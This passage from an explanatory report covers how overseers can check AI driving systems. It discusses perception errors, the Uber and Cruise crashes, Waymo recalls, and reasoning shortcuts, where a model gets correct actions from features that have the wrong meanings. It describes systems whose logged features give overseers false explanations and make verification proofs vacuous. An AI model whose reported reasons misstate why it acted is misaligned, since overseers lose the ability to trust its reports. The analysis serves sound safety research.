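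Pham Cong and Luong ran the same detector on each image at low and high resolution, fed both outputs to a braking rule, and scored each resulting action against the true scene. The score penalizes braking too little, braking without need, and changing commands. In 3,376 frames from the nuScenes driving dataset, the higher resolution changed the score in only 273, or about 8%.

Better perception also made some actions worse. Across several datasets and driving systems, 34% to 62% of the upgrades that changed the score made it worse. In one frame, the low-resolution detector missed a bus beside the car's path, so an error in locating the bus could not affect the car's driving. The high-resolution detector found the bus but wrongly placed it in the path, and the car braked hard for no reason.

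On a larger set of 850 scenes, using the higher resolution everywhere did not reliably improve braking. Upgrading only the frames where it helped most, at most one in five, removed 31% of the loss, but choosing those frames required knowledge of the true scene. No real system has that knowledge, but the result shows how weakly detection quality and decision quality are linked. An overseer who receives a more accurate g cannot assume that the whole system has become safer. These scores are for single decisions and do not show how the differences would accumulate over a drive.

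### Testing the planner with hypothetical objects

If only some errors matter, it is useful to know which ones before they occur. *Check Your Blind Spots* shows how to find out from the policy. Pham Cong and colleagues start with the detections from a low-resolution image and the action they lead to. They then insert a hypothetical object at one location after another and check whether the action changes. In symbols, if S is the list of detected objects, the sensitive locations are those x for which:

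f(S ∪ {object at x}) ≠ f(S)

For the braking rule, this region is a corridor of road ahead. In the example of a car travelling at 10 m/s, a stationary object anywhere in the corridor up to 52 metres away would change the action if nothing else is in front of the car. If the car is already slowing down for something, another object changes the action only within about 16 metres, where it would trigger hard braking. If the car is already braking hard, no additional object can change the action.

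A phantom may have caused that hard braking, so the method also checks the detections on which the current action depends. It runs the detector at high resolution on those objects and on the sensitive region, updates the action, and repeats until there is nothing new to check. Pham Cong and colleagues allowed at most three rounds in their experiments.

On three driving datasets, the selective method led to the same action as processing the whole image at high resolution in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, while processing only 22% to 27% as many pixels. Among the frames where the low-resolution image had led to a different action, the full method, which checks both existing detections and hypothetical objects, corrected 87% to 92%. This fell to 39% to 44% without the check on existing detections, and to 76% to 87% without the hypothetical objects.

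They also tested the method in a closed loop, on 155 simulated routes with three runs each:

| Perception | Necessary braking episodes missed per run | Unnecessary hard braking per run | Runs with a preventable collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low resolution | 0.44 | 4.25 | 1.5% |
| High resolution everywhere | 0.33 | 3.97 | 1.1% |
| Selective | 0.28 | 3.07 | 0.4% |

The selective method did best on all three measures, although its advantage over full high resolution was statistically clear only for unnecessary hard braking.

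Pham Cong and colleagues prove that, for certain simple policies, including the braking rule, the selective method always leads to the same action as processing the whole image at high resolution. The proof assumes that the detector finds the same objects in a cropped image as in the whole one, and that the crops cover every sensitive location. Real images satisfy these conditions only approximately. More importantly, the proof guarantees only that the action matches the one based on the detector's full-resolution output, which may be wrong. Depending on the dataset, the selective method found 41% to 75% of the objects that required braking and that the detector had missed at low resolution. For pedestrians and cyclists, it found only 24% to 45%.

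An overseer benefits from being able to question the policy f, because she can work out from it where on the road an undetected object would be dangerous, and so where the perception module g most needs to be reliable. She can't work out from f whether g is reliable there.

*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related test to decide when a car should ask a larger, slower model for help. The system generates several plausible versions of the scene, plans a route through each, and calculates how much resolving the uncertainty would reduce the planning cost on average. It asks for help only when the expected reduction justifies the delay and expense. In simulation, this halved unnecessary requests compared with asking at fixed intervals, and the car reached its destination more often. But the scenes differ only in the positions of objects the car has already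 detected, so an object it missed completely does not appear in any of them.

### Passing uncertainty to the policy

Perception can also pass its uncertainty to the policy, which can then be more careful when it matters. Hard features discard this uncertainty, since pedestrian scores of 0.49 and 0.01 both become "no pedestrian".

A soft feature lets the policy weigh the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a pedestrian is present. Stopping has the lower expected harm when p × (harm of not stopping for a pedestrian) is greater than (1 − p) × (harm of stopping for nothing). If the first mistake is 99 times as bad as the second, the car should stop whenever p is above 1%. A cutoff of 0.5 treats the two mistakes as equally bad. The rule "stop if the pedestrian score is above 0.01" is just as readable as the original and far more cautious, although soft features allow leakage.

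*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of passing on uncertainty about an object's type. It compares two neural networks that predict where other road users will go. Their designs are nearly the same, but HAICU can receive the probability of each object type along with the object's position and motion, while Trajectron++ receives only the position and motion. Both pass their predictions to the same planner, which keeps the car out of areas where another road user is likely to be. A baseline assumes that each road user keeps its current velocity.

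Shah and colleagues ran the planner in closed-loop simulation on the nuPlan benchmark, where other road users react to the car. These are the overall driving scores, with standard errors of 0.04 to 0.06:

| Prediction method | Looking 3 seconds ahead | Looking 8 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, no type probabilities | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAICU, designed for type probabilities | 0.72 | 0.79 |
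| Constant velocity | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The difference between the two networks is clear at 8 seconds but could be due to chance at 3 seconds. At 8 seconds, HAICU predicted positions less accurately than Trajectron++ but better described the range of places where a road user might be. Shah and colleagues conclude that describing this range well matters more to a planner that uses all of it.

However, nuPlan does not supply type probabilities. HAICU was trained on a different dataset that includes them, but had none during the driving test. The result may show that training with uncertainty leads to better predictions, but it is not direct evidence that passing uncertainty to a planner during a drive makes the drive safer.

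The size of the reported uncertainty also matters. HAICU was too cautious, and when Shah and colleagues shrank its uncertainty to a third, the driving score rose from 0.73 to 0.77. When they made it five times as large, the score fell to 0.64. Shrinking the uncertainty to a quarter let the car make more progress but cut its average time to collision from 3.19 to 2.27 seconds. With Trajectron++, rescaling had no consistent effect on progress or time to collision, because its uncertainty predicted its errors poorly.

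The cautious stop rule has the same weakness. Its 1% threshold makes sense only if pedestrians are present in about 1% of the cases that receive a score of 0.01. If g gives a score of 0.001 to the pedestrian in the dark coat, the car drives on because the score is below the threshold.

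## Two road crashes: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

The records of two crashes, involving an Uber test car in 2018 and a Cruise driverless taxi in 2023, are detailed enough to trace how a feature reported by the perception system led, through a rule, to an action. Neither company's car ran on a short policy that anyone could read in full. But investigators and the companies later described many of the rules in plain language, so we can ask what an overseer could have found by reading them before the crashes.

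### Tempe: four labels and a path for each

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with a human operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the drive from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the main account of the crash.

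The perception module combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, and gave each object one of four labels: vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". The software then predicted the object's path from its label and its past positions. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the rules for doing this:

- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane.
- An "other" object would stay where it was, and it counted as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path.
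- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no assumed destination. The software could predict her path from her speed, but only while it kept labelling her as a pedestrian.
- When an object's label changed, the software ignored its earlier positions.

The last rule meant that every change of label made a moving person look stationary, because calculating speed takes more than one position. The table shows what happened as the car approached at about 44 mph (20 m/s). Its last column is a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, using v²/(2d) and ignoring the time brakes take to build up force.

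| Seconds before impact | Label | Assumed path | Braking needed to stop in time (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | 2.0 |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | 2.5 |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | 2.7 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane | 2.7 to 3.9 |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | 4.0 |
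| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | 8.4 |

The perception module detected the woman about 350 feet (107 metres) away, when gentle braking would have been enough, and tracked her until the crash. Its error was that it never labelled her a "pedestrian". The label "bicycle" was close to the truth, since she was pushing one, but it led to the wrong prediction because the rule assumed that bicycles travel along the road.

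Before the crash, an overseer could have checked where the software would predict a person crossing between crosswalks would go under each label. Under "vehicle" or "bicycle", it would predict movement along the road, and under "other", no movement. Under "pedestrian", it would predict movement across the road, but only if the label stayed the same for long enough to measure the person's speed. This check takes a few minutes and requires no access to the perception module.

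Uber had good reason to make it. According to the NTSB, the company's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Its operators had occasionally met people crossing between crosswalks, and their training covered such encounters. But an overseer reading the rules could not have learned how often the labels would change without recordings of the perception module's output.

### Tempe: the braking rule and the operator

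The rules for emergencies had a separate fault. The software declared an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then held back its braking for one second. During that second, it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. If the car could still avoid the collision within those limits, it braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

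A careful reader could have found the problem with simple arithmetic. The braking needed to avoid a fixed obstacle rises as the car gets closer, so a car that already needs more than 7 m/s² will need even more after waiting a second. Unless the hazard moved away or the car could steer around it, the rules led to gradual slowing in the cases that called for the hardest braking.

Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. So its engineers had written a dangerous rule to compensate for unreliable perception. At Tempe, the delay lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

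The design relied on the operator to step in, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. The tablet beside her showed the route and the car's movement. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators were among the contributing factors. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

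Uber had also removed two safeguards. About five months earlier, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed that the sensors worked ideally, the factory system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

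After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's past positions when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and removed the delay. Uber then replayed the crash data through a newer version of the software and reported to the NTSB that it labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version also contained other changes, so the simulation cannot show how much of the improvement came from better labels and how much from better rules.

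### San Francisco: a person under the car, reported as a side impact

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Koopman (2024) pieced together the sequence of events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. One was a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise published with redactions. The other was a law firm's report on the company's disclosures rather than the safety of its cars, which Cruise (2024) submitted to a California regulator. Koopman warns that both may present Cruise as favourably as possible.

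The Cruise car had tracked the woman correctly as she walked across its lane and stopped in front of the Nissan. Its software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but did not account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. About a second later the Cruise car lost track of her, and after that it recognized her only intermittently.

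The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 21.5 feet ahead. According to Exponent's analysis, the car would have missed her if it had started to brake at that moment, although Cruise describes the collision as unavoidable. No human driver could have reacted so quickly, but fast reactions are supposed to be an advantage of automation. The car sent its braking command 0.25 seconds before impact, in response to an unidentified obstacle, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

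The next decision caused the dragging. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a collision detection subsystem that identified the type of collision and selected a response. Depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed, the car would either pull over out of traffic or stay where it was. Here is the sequence:

1. *True state:* the car had hit a pedestrian with its front bumper, and she was underneath it.
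2. *Reported feature:* side impact.
3. *Rule:* after this kind of side impact, pull over.
4. *Action:* the car moved off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

A map error contributed, because the software did not recognize that the car was already in the outermost lane. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs after the collision but did not identify or track them. The car stopped only because her body was making a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

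Perception clearly failed, since it misclassified the collision and lost track of a person within view. But Koopman also criticizes the decision to move. He thinks a car that has hit something should stay still until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone under the car, and should wait briefly for remote staff to look. Exponent likewise accepted that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and not driven on without checking.

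An overseer could have seen from the rule alone that it needed a further condition, such as confirmation that nobody is under the car. The rule lets one uncertain label decide whether the car stays still or pulls over. Staying still unnecessarily blocks a lane, but pulling over with someone underneath can cause terrible injuries. The overseer could not have predicted this particular mistake, though, because it depended on details such as how much of the area beside the car the lidar covered.

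The Cruise car also accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because a learned predictor indicated that she would be gone before the car arrived. No false perception was involved and the prediction was correct, but Koopman argues that the acceleration was inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A reader could have compared the car's policy with that law without knowing how accurate the predictor was.

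Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and reported that the updated software would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, one million miles of test driving would have about a 1% to 10% chance of producing one. Reading the rule is a much more practical way to find such a rare fault than waiting for it to appear in testing.

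### Waymo's record and its recalls

Cars that rely on learned perception can also have a good safety record. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, reports that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (cited in Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). This is the company's own comparison, and it measures the whole system rather than perception alone, but such a rate would be hard to achieve if perception often missed people or vehicles. Cars with a low average crash rate can still have specific faults, and Waymo has described several in recall filings.

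Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a case in which the car responded wrongly to a correct perception. In April 2026, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. Better perception would not have prevented this, but someone reading the policy could have asked why the car would slow down for such water rather than stop.

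Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers freeway construction zones, describes a more mixed set of causes. In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognize signs closing a ramp and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributed the defect to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognize the construction zone, or both. An overseer could distinguish these causes in each incident by checking the car's logs. The priorities were wrong if the software had reported a construction zone and the car entered it anyway, while perception was at fault if the software had reported none.

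Waymo updated both recognition and priorities in June and resumed freeway driving. But its cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. California then barred them from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. It recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars, and Rivers reported on 30 November that the company was still working on a permanent fix. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Public accounts of the autumn incidents do not establish whether recognition or priorities failed.

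The school-bus case in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) is especially relevant to oversight because an old rule became dangerous when the software feeding it changed. Waymo's cars had a rule to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, the company released a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. The software then began to classify cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it or another priority vehicle, and the cars drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

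The rule predated the update, so an overseer who compared only the old and new rules would have found nothing to explain the change. But she could have noticed that the rule against blocking a bus could override the duty to stay stopped for it. Waymo's fix reversed that priority. The company knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses. Most of the violations occurred after the company said it had deployed the update.

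## Correct actions from wrongly learned features

In Tempe and San Francisco, wrong features led to wrong actions, and the crashes exposed the errors. A perception module can also output wrong features that lead to the right action every time. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. The system applies correct rules and reaches correct decisions, but its features have the wrong meanings. This differs from leakage, where a feature may be accurate but carry extra information. Language models that reason in text can have a similar fault, but the stop rule is the simplest example.

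### How the stop rule hides a mix-up

Suppose engineers write the rule "stop if a pedestrian or a red light is present" by hand and train g only on dashcam images labelled with the correct action. As Marconato and colleagues explain, this is common because feature labels are expensive. Here is what may happen with one image:

1. The image shows a pedestrian crossing in front of a green light, and its label is "stop".
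2. The perception module g reports "red light = 1, pedestrian = 0".
3. The policy f applies the rule and outputs "stop".
4. The output matches the label, so the error is zero and training leaves g unchanged.

The same can happen with all the other pedestrians. Nothing in this procedure connects the word "pedestrian" to people in the image. During training, the two names are just the two inputs of an "or", so swapping them doesn't change the output.

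The mix-up does no harm if people only want correct stops and starts under this one rule, but it matters once someone relies on the features' names.

An overseer who asks why the car stopped will get a false explanation. The log entry is "red light", but the light was green and a person was crossing.

Wrongly learned features can also make formal verification vacuous. If g reports every pedestrian as a red light, "pedestrian" may never be 1. A proof that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is 1 would then be valid but cover no situation the car meets.

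The most dangerous consequence appears when engineers reuse g with a new rule. Suppose they put it in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. During an emergency call, a person steps into the road. The perception module outputs "red light = 1, pedestrian = 0", so the policy allows the ambulance to cross the red light and it drives at the person. This is the reverse of Waymo's school-bus case, because here a sensible new rule makes the old perception module dangerous.

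### Twenty-seven ways to be right

The stop rule is small enough to count every possible mix-up. The true state is neither, pedestrian only, red light only, or both. A *mapping* lists what g reports in each of these states. These are four of the mappings that always produce the correct action:

| True state | Correct | Swapped | All "red light" | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | neither | neither | neither |
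| Pedestrian only | pedestrian only | red light only | red light only | both |
| Red light only | red light only | pedestrian only | red light only | pedestrian only |
| Both | both | both | red light only | red light only |

"Neither" is the only state that leads to "go", so g must report it correctly. Each of the other three states leads to "stop", so g can report it as any of the three. That gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings that fit the data perfectly, and 26 of them are wrong.

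In 12 of the 27 wrong mappings, g always reports a pedestrian who is there, though it may also report one who isn't. The other 15 are worse because g misses a pedestrian in at least one state, so an ambulance using one of them would sometimes drive at people.

Correct actions alone cannot show which of the 27 mappings a trained system has learned. The chance that it has learned a wrong one need not be 26 in 27, because training does not pick mappings at random.

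### The general count

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, proved the general result. Let α (alpha) be a mapping from true features c to reported features. It fits the data perfectly if

f(α(c)) = f(c) for every combination c that occurs in the training data.

The number of reasoning shortcuts is the number of mappings that pass this test, minus one for the correct mapping.

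The count is simple when every combination occurs in training and g can learn any mapping. If M states lead to the same action, g can map each of them to any of the M, which gives M^M possibilities. The total is the product of these numbers over all actions. For the stop rule, it is 1¹ × 3³ = 27.

The number of mappings that fit the data grows very quickly as features are added. Suppose the car also has a "green light" feature and may go only if the light is green, no red light is showing and the road is free of pedestrians. Seven of the eight states now lead to "stop", so 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings fit.

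The theorem assumes that each image has definite true features, that those features determine the correct action, that the rules in f are correct, and that the system fits its training data perfectly. Real systems meet these conditions only approximately.

The count also assumes that the network handles all images with the same true features alike. A real network might label pedestrians correctly by day but as red lights at night, which is a mixture of two mappings. If two mappings fit the data, so do infinitely many mixtures of them. But for many common ways of combining uncertain features with logic, the introduction by Marconato and colleagues shows that if no wrong mapping fits on its own, no mixture containing one fits either.

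### Why more data of the same kind does not help

A wrong mapping that passes the test gives the correct action on every image of a kind found in the training data. So another million dashcam images of those kinds, labelled "stop" or "go", would fit all 27 mappings as well as the first thousand did.

Training images with new combinations of features can rule out some wrong mappings, but not all. If no training image showed a pedestrian and a red light together, g could map that state to any of the four, and 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 mappings would fit. Adding such images reduces the number to 27, and more images with action labels cannot reduce it further.

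Some rules leave less room for error. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a network reads handwritten digits but learns only from their sums. If it trains on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, it could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut, provided the network reads each digit separately. The sum 5 + 5 = 10 determines how it must read 5, and the other sums then determine the rest. The stop rule has no equivalent of 5 + 5, because more than one combination of its features leads to "stop", so that action can't identify a single combination.

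### Good scores for actions, poor scores for features

In 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues tested whether systems learn shortcuts when they could learn the correct features. They used three methods of combining a network with rules: DeepProbLog, which calculates with probabilities; logic tensor networks, which use degrees of truth; and the semantic loss, which penalizes a network for breaking the rules.

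In one task, the systems had to say whether an odd number of three bits were 1. The training data contained every combination, and the systems received the true bits as input, so they only had to copy them. For each method, all 30 well-fitted systems still learned a shortcut. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, again with every combination in the data, 83% to 100% of the systems learned a shortcut, depending on the method.

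Marconato and colleagues then tried harder tasks, including BDD-OIA, which uses frames from real drives. A system must decide from each frame whether the car may move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. It uses 21 yes-or-no features, such as "road clear", and rules that connect them to the actions. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are high only when a system makes few false reports and misses little. Ranges in the table span the results of the three methods, and the BDD-OIA results are for DeepProbLog.

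| Task | Training signal | Score for answers or actions | Score for features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums, 16 of 100 possible pairs | sums | 85.1 to 99.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Digit sums, a few pairs | sums | 67.4 to 99.5 | 0.0 |
| The same pairs | sums and products | 98.3 to 100 | 98.3 to 99.8 |
| BDD-OIA | actions | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| BDD-OIA | actions, with a reward for varied features | 72.1 | 48.1 |
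| BDD-OIA | actions and feature labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| BDD-OIA | feature labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

The systems in the first row added well while misreading nearly every digit. The driving results are less extreme but more relevant to oversight. Someone choosing among the four BDD-OIA systems by their actions would pick the one that scored 72.1, even though its features were about 12 points worse than those of the systems trained with feature labels.

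Shortcuts explain only part of the shortfall on BDD-OIA. Even with feature labels, the features scored only about 60, partly because they are hard to recognize and partly because many of the labels for left turns were wrong. But in the systems trained on actions alone, for some actions g output the same combination of features whatever was in the scene, which is a typical sign of shortcuts.

An overseer can detect the pedestrian mix-up much more easily than developers can prevent it. She needs photographs of pedestrians without red lights, and she has to check the reported features instead of the action. A confusion matrix (a table of how often g reported each true state as each possible state) would show the fault immediately. This works only for the combinations in her test set, which someone has to label.

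### Looking for ambiguity in the rules

Researchers can examine the rules to find out whether a shortcut is possible before they train a network. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) check whether the rules and known answers allow more than one way to assign meanings to the network's outputs.

They prove that if swapping the meanings of two features leaves every constraint satisfied, the rules allow a shortcut. The stop rule allows one because "pedestrian or red light" is equivalent to "red light or pedestrian". An overseer can find such symmetries by reading f, and so learn which features she cannot assume were learned correctly.

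However, passing the check does not show that the features were learned correctly. Suppose three outputs stand for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and the only constraint is that each digit is one more than the last, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two digits breaks the constraint, but replacing each digit with the next still satisfies it.

Symmetry is also common in sequential tasks. Marconato and colleagues describe a game in which an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. Since the order doesn't matter, the agent can confuse the names of the two objects and still play perfectly. This causes errors only if a later task requires a specific one.

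To find shortcuts that the simple check misses, Takemura and colleagues built a program that searches for every alternative assignment. The general problem is coNP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, but the program took about half a second on a version of BDD-OIA. It found at least 10,000 alternatives, the point at which they had set it to stop. (These are ways of renaming features, so the number is not comparable with the 27 mappings, which are ways of reporting whole situations.)

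They also tried to remove the shortcuts by fixing the meaning of one feature at a time. On simple digit tasks, fixing one or two was enough. On BDD-OIA, their program had to fix all 21, which amounts to giving up on learning features from actions. This result may be too pessimistic, because they used a handful of artificial examples, and the real training data could rule out some alternatives. On a second driving task, the program failed to remove the shortcuts within 100 rounds.

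### What each remedy removes

The usual remedies work by adding conditions that some of the wrong mappings fail. This table applies them to the stop rule, assuming that training includes every combination of features:

| Added to the action labels | What developers must supply | Mappings left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nothing | 27 |
| Reconstruction | a network that can redraw the image from the features | 6 |
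| A second task: emergency driving | correct actions for an ambulance | 4 |
| Labels for "pedestrian" | one feature label per image | 4 |
| Labels for both features | two feature labels per image | 1 |
| Prototypes | a few labelled examples | 1, if similar images group together |
| Separate processing | the location of each pedestrian and light | 1 |
| Ensemble | several perception modules | 27, but with a warning |

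*Feature labels* are the most direct remedy. On BDD-OIA, they raised the feature score from 39.4 to 60.5 and lowered the action score by about 3 points. But 21 yes-or-no features can combine in over two million ways, and a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get others wrong. Developers can save money by getting labels from a general-purpose AI model, though Marconato and colleagues warn that such models make mistakes even with basic concepts.

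Labelling only the features that matter most is a good compromise. With labels for "pedestrian" alone, all four remaining mappings report pedestrians correctly. They differ only in whether g reports a red light when a pedestrian is present, and an ambulance would be safe with any of them.

*Extra tasks* can achieve the same thing without feature labels. An ambulance on a call should drive through a red light but stop for a pedestrian, so training on its correct actions forces g to distinguish red lights from pedestrians. In the digit experiments, learning sums and products together gave nearly perfect features, but learning sums together with which digit is larger can leave a shortcut. For example, a network that reads 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 still gets both answers right for the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2).

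Developers can sometimes get a similar effect by adding a fact to the rules, such as that red and green lights never show together. If g recognizes green lights, it can then no longer classify a pedestrian at a green light as a red light. Adding the fact takes almost no work, but an expert has to notice the ambiguity first, and there has to be a fact that resolves it.

*Reconstruction* requires the features to contain enough information to redraw the image. g therefore cannot map different states to the same one, so the three "stop" states can only be permuted, in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. g can still swap "pedestrian" and "red light", because a decoder can learn to draw a person whenever it receives "red light". In the experiment with 16 pairs of digits, adding reconstruction alone left the feature scores at about zero. Redrawing a street scene from a few features is also hard.

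*Prototypes* need far fewer labels. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025), the network turns each image into a point in an abstract space. Each feature value's prototype is the average position of its labelled examples, and a new image gets the value whose prototype is nearest. Training still uses the rules, but images that resemble the labelled examples stay close to them in that space.

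With one labelled example per concept, this raised the feature score from 4 to 96 on a digit task and from 25 to 94 on a task with geometric shapes. These gains depend on images of the same thing grouping together, which is more plausible for handwritten digits than for pedestrians seen from different angles, in different light and behind parked cars. In Marconato and colleagues' comparison on BDD-OIA, neither prototypes nor ordinary feature labels prevented every shortcut.

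*Separate processing* means that g processes each object on its own. In the 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues, separate processing reduced the share of systems with shortcuts from at least 83% to zero, both for the three bits and for the digit sums. A network that receives two digits at once can read 3 and 5 as 4 and 4. If it has to read each digit on its own, 4 + 4 = 8 forces it to read 4 correctly, and the same is true of every other digit.

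The remedy fails when the data lack such examples. The systems trained on 16 of the 100 pairs all used separate processing but still misread almost every digit.

Separate processing is also harder to apply to a street scene. If "pedestrian" could depend only on the pedestrians in the image and "red light" only on the lights, a single mapping would remain. But someone would first have to locate the pedestrians and lights, which is much of what g is supposed to do. A tool that cuts out objects without naming them does not solve this, because g could still label every person a red light.

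*Ensembles* reveal shortcuts without removing them. Marconato and colleagues describe a method called bears, in which developers train 5 to 10 perception modules on the same task and penalize them for learning the same mapping. One module may report pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse. All of them may agree about green lights if the task leaves no room for confusing those with anything else. Disagreement shows which features are ambiguous and where a few labels would help most. Agreement is weaker evidence that the modules learned a feature correctly, since they could all have learned the same shortcut.

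Whether developers combine the modules' decisions or average their scores first can affect the result. Suppose half of the modules report a lone pedestrian as "pedestrian only" and half as "red light only". Every module leads to "stop", so the combined decision should be "stop" too. But if developers average the scores first, each feature gets 0.5. A policy that treats the two scores as independent will then calculate a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance that the road is clear, even though no module reported a clear road.

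An ensemble is most useful when developers have few labels. A single network trained on actions usually gives no warning that it has learned features wrongly, because it tends to be very confident even about those features.

### When the system learns the rules as well

So far, f has been correct and fixed. In many concept bottleneck models, developers train f too, which creates more ways to get correct answers for the wrong reasons. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) use the term *joint reasoning shortcuts* for cases where the features, the rule or both are wrong, but together they give correct answers on the training data.

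Their main example is deciding whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data contain every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. A system can get all of these pairs right by replacing each even digit with 0 and each odd digit with 1, then subtracting the second from the first. Two even digits or two odd digits give 0, and an odd digit followed by an even one gives 1. But an even digit followed by an odd one gives −1, which is not a valid answer. Even with only the digits 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count about 100,000 joint shortcuts in the task of judging odd and even sums.

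They trained concept bottleneck models without feature labels on three tasks, then matched the learned features to the true ones as well as possible. To score the learned rule separately, they gave it the true features and checked its answers. These are the F1 scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100:

| Task | Answers | Features | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Whether the sum is odd | 90 | 9 | 54 |
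| Classifying scenes of simple objects | 99 | 19 | 1 |

The first task has no shortcuts when the network reads each digit separately, and the model learned both the features and the rule. On the other two tasks, its answers were mostly correct, but its features were poor and its rule was no better than guessing.

Most of the remedies no longer helped. Feature labels improved the features, but adding reconstruction or a reward for varied features didn't improve them further. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to give altered copies of an image the same features, didn't either, although it stopped the network from merging different digits into one.

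Feature labels were not enough either. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a model on the three kinds of pair and tested it on the missing kind. Without feature labels, it scored 99 on familiar pairs and 1 on new ones. With labels for every digit, it scored 97 on familiar pairs and 40 on new ones. It reached 97 on both only when they also trained the rule directly, by giving it the true digits with the correct answers.

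When the features are labelled, the remaining fault is in the policy f, where an overseer has a chance of finding it. Delfosse and colleagues found such a fault involving the enemy paddle in Pong. Features learned without labels have no names until someone matches them to human concepts after training. If the policy then looks strange, the overseer cannot tell whether the system learned a bad policy or someone misnamed its features.

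## How features carry information beyond their names

A reported feature can carry extra information, called leakage, even when the feature is right every time. Leakage happens mainly when g reports a score instead of a yes or no.

### A coin flip hidden in a score

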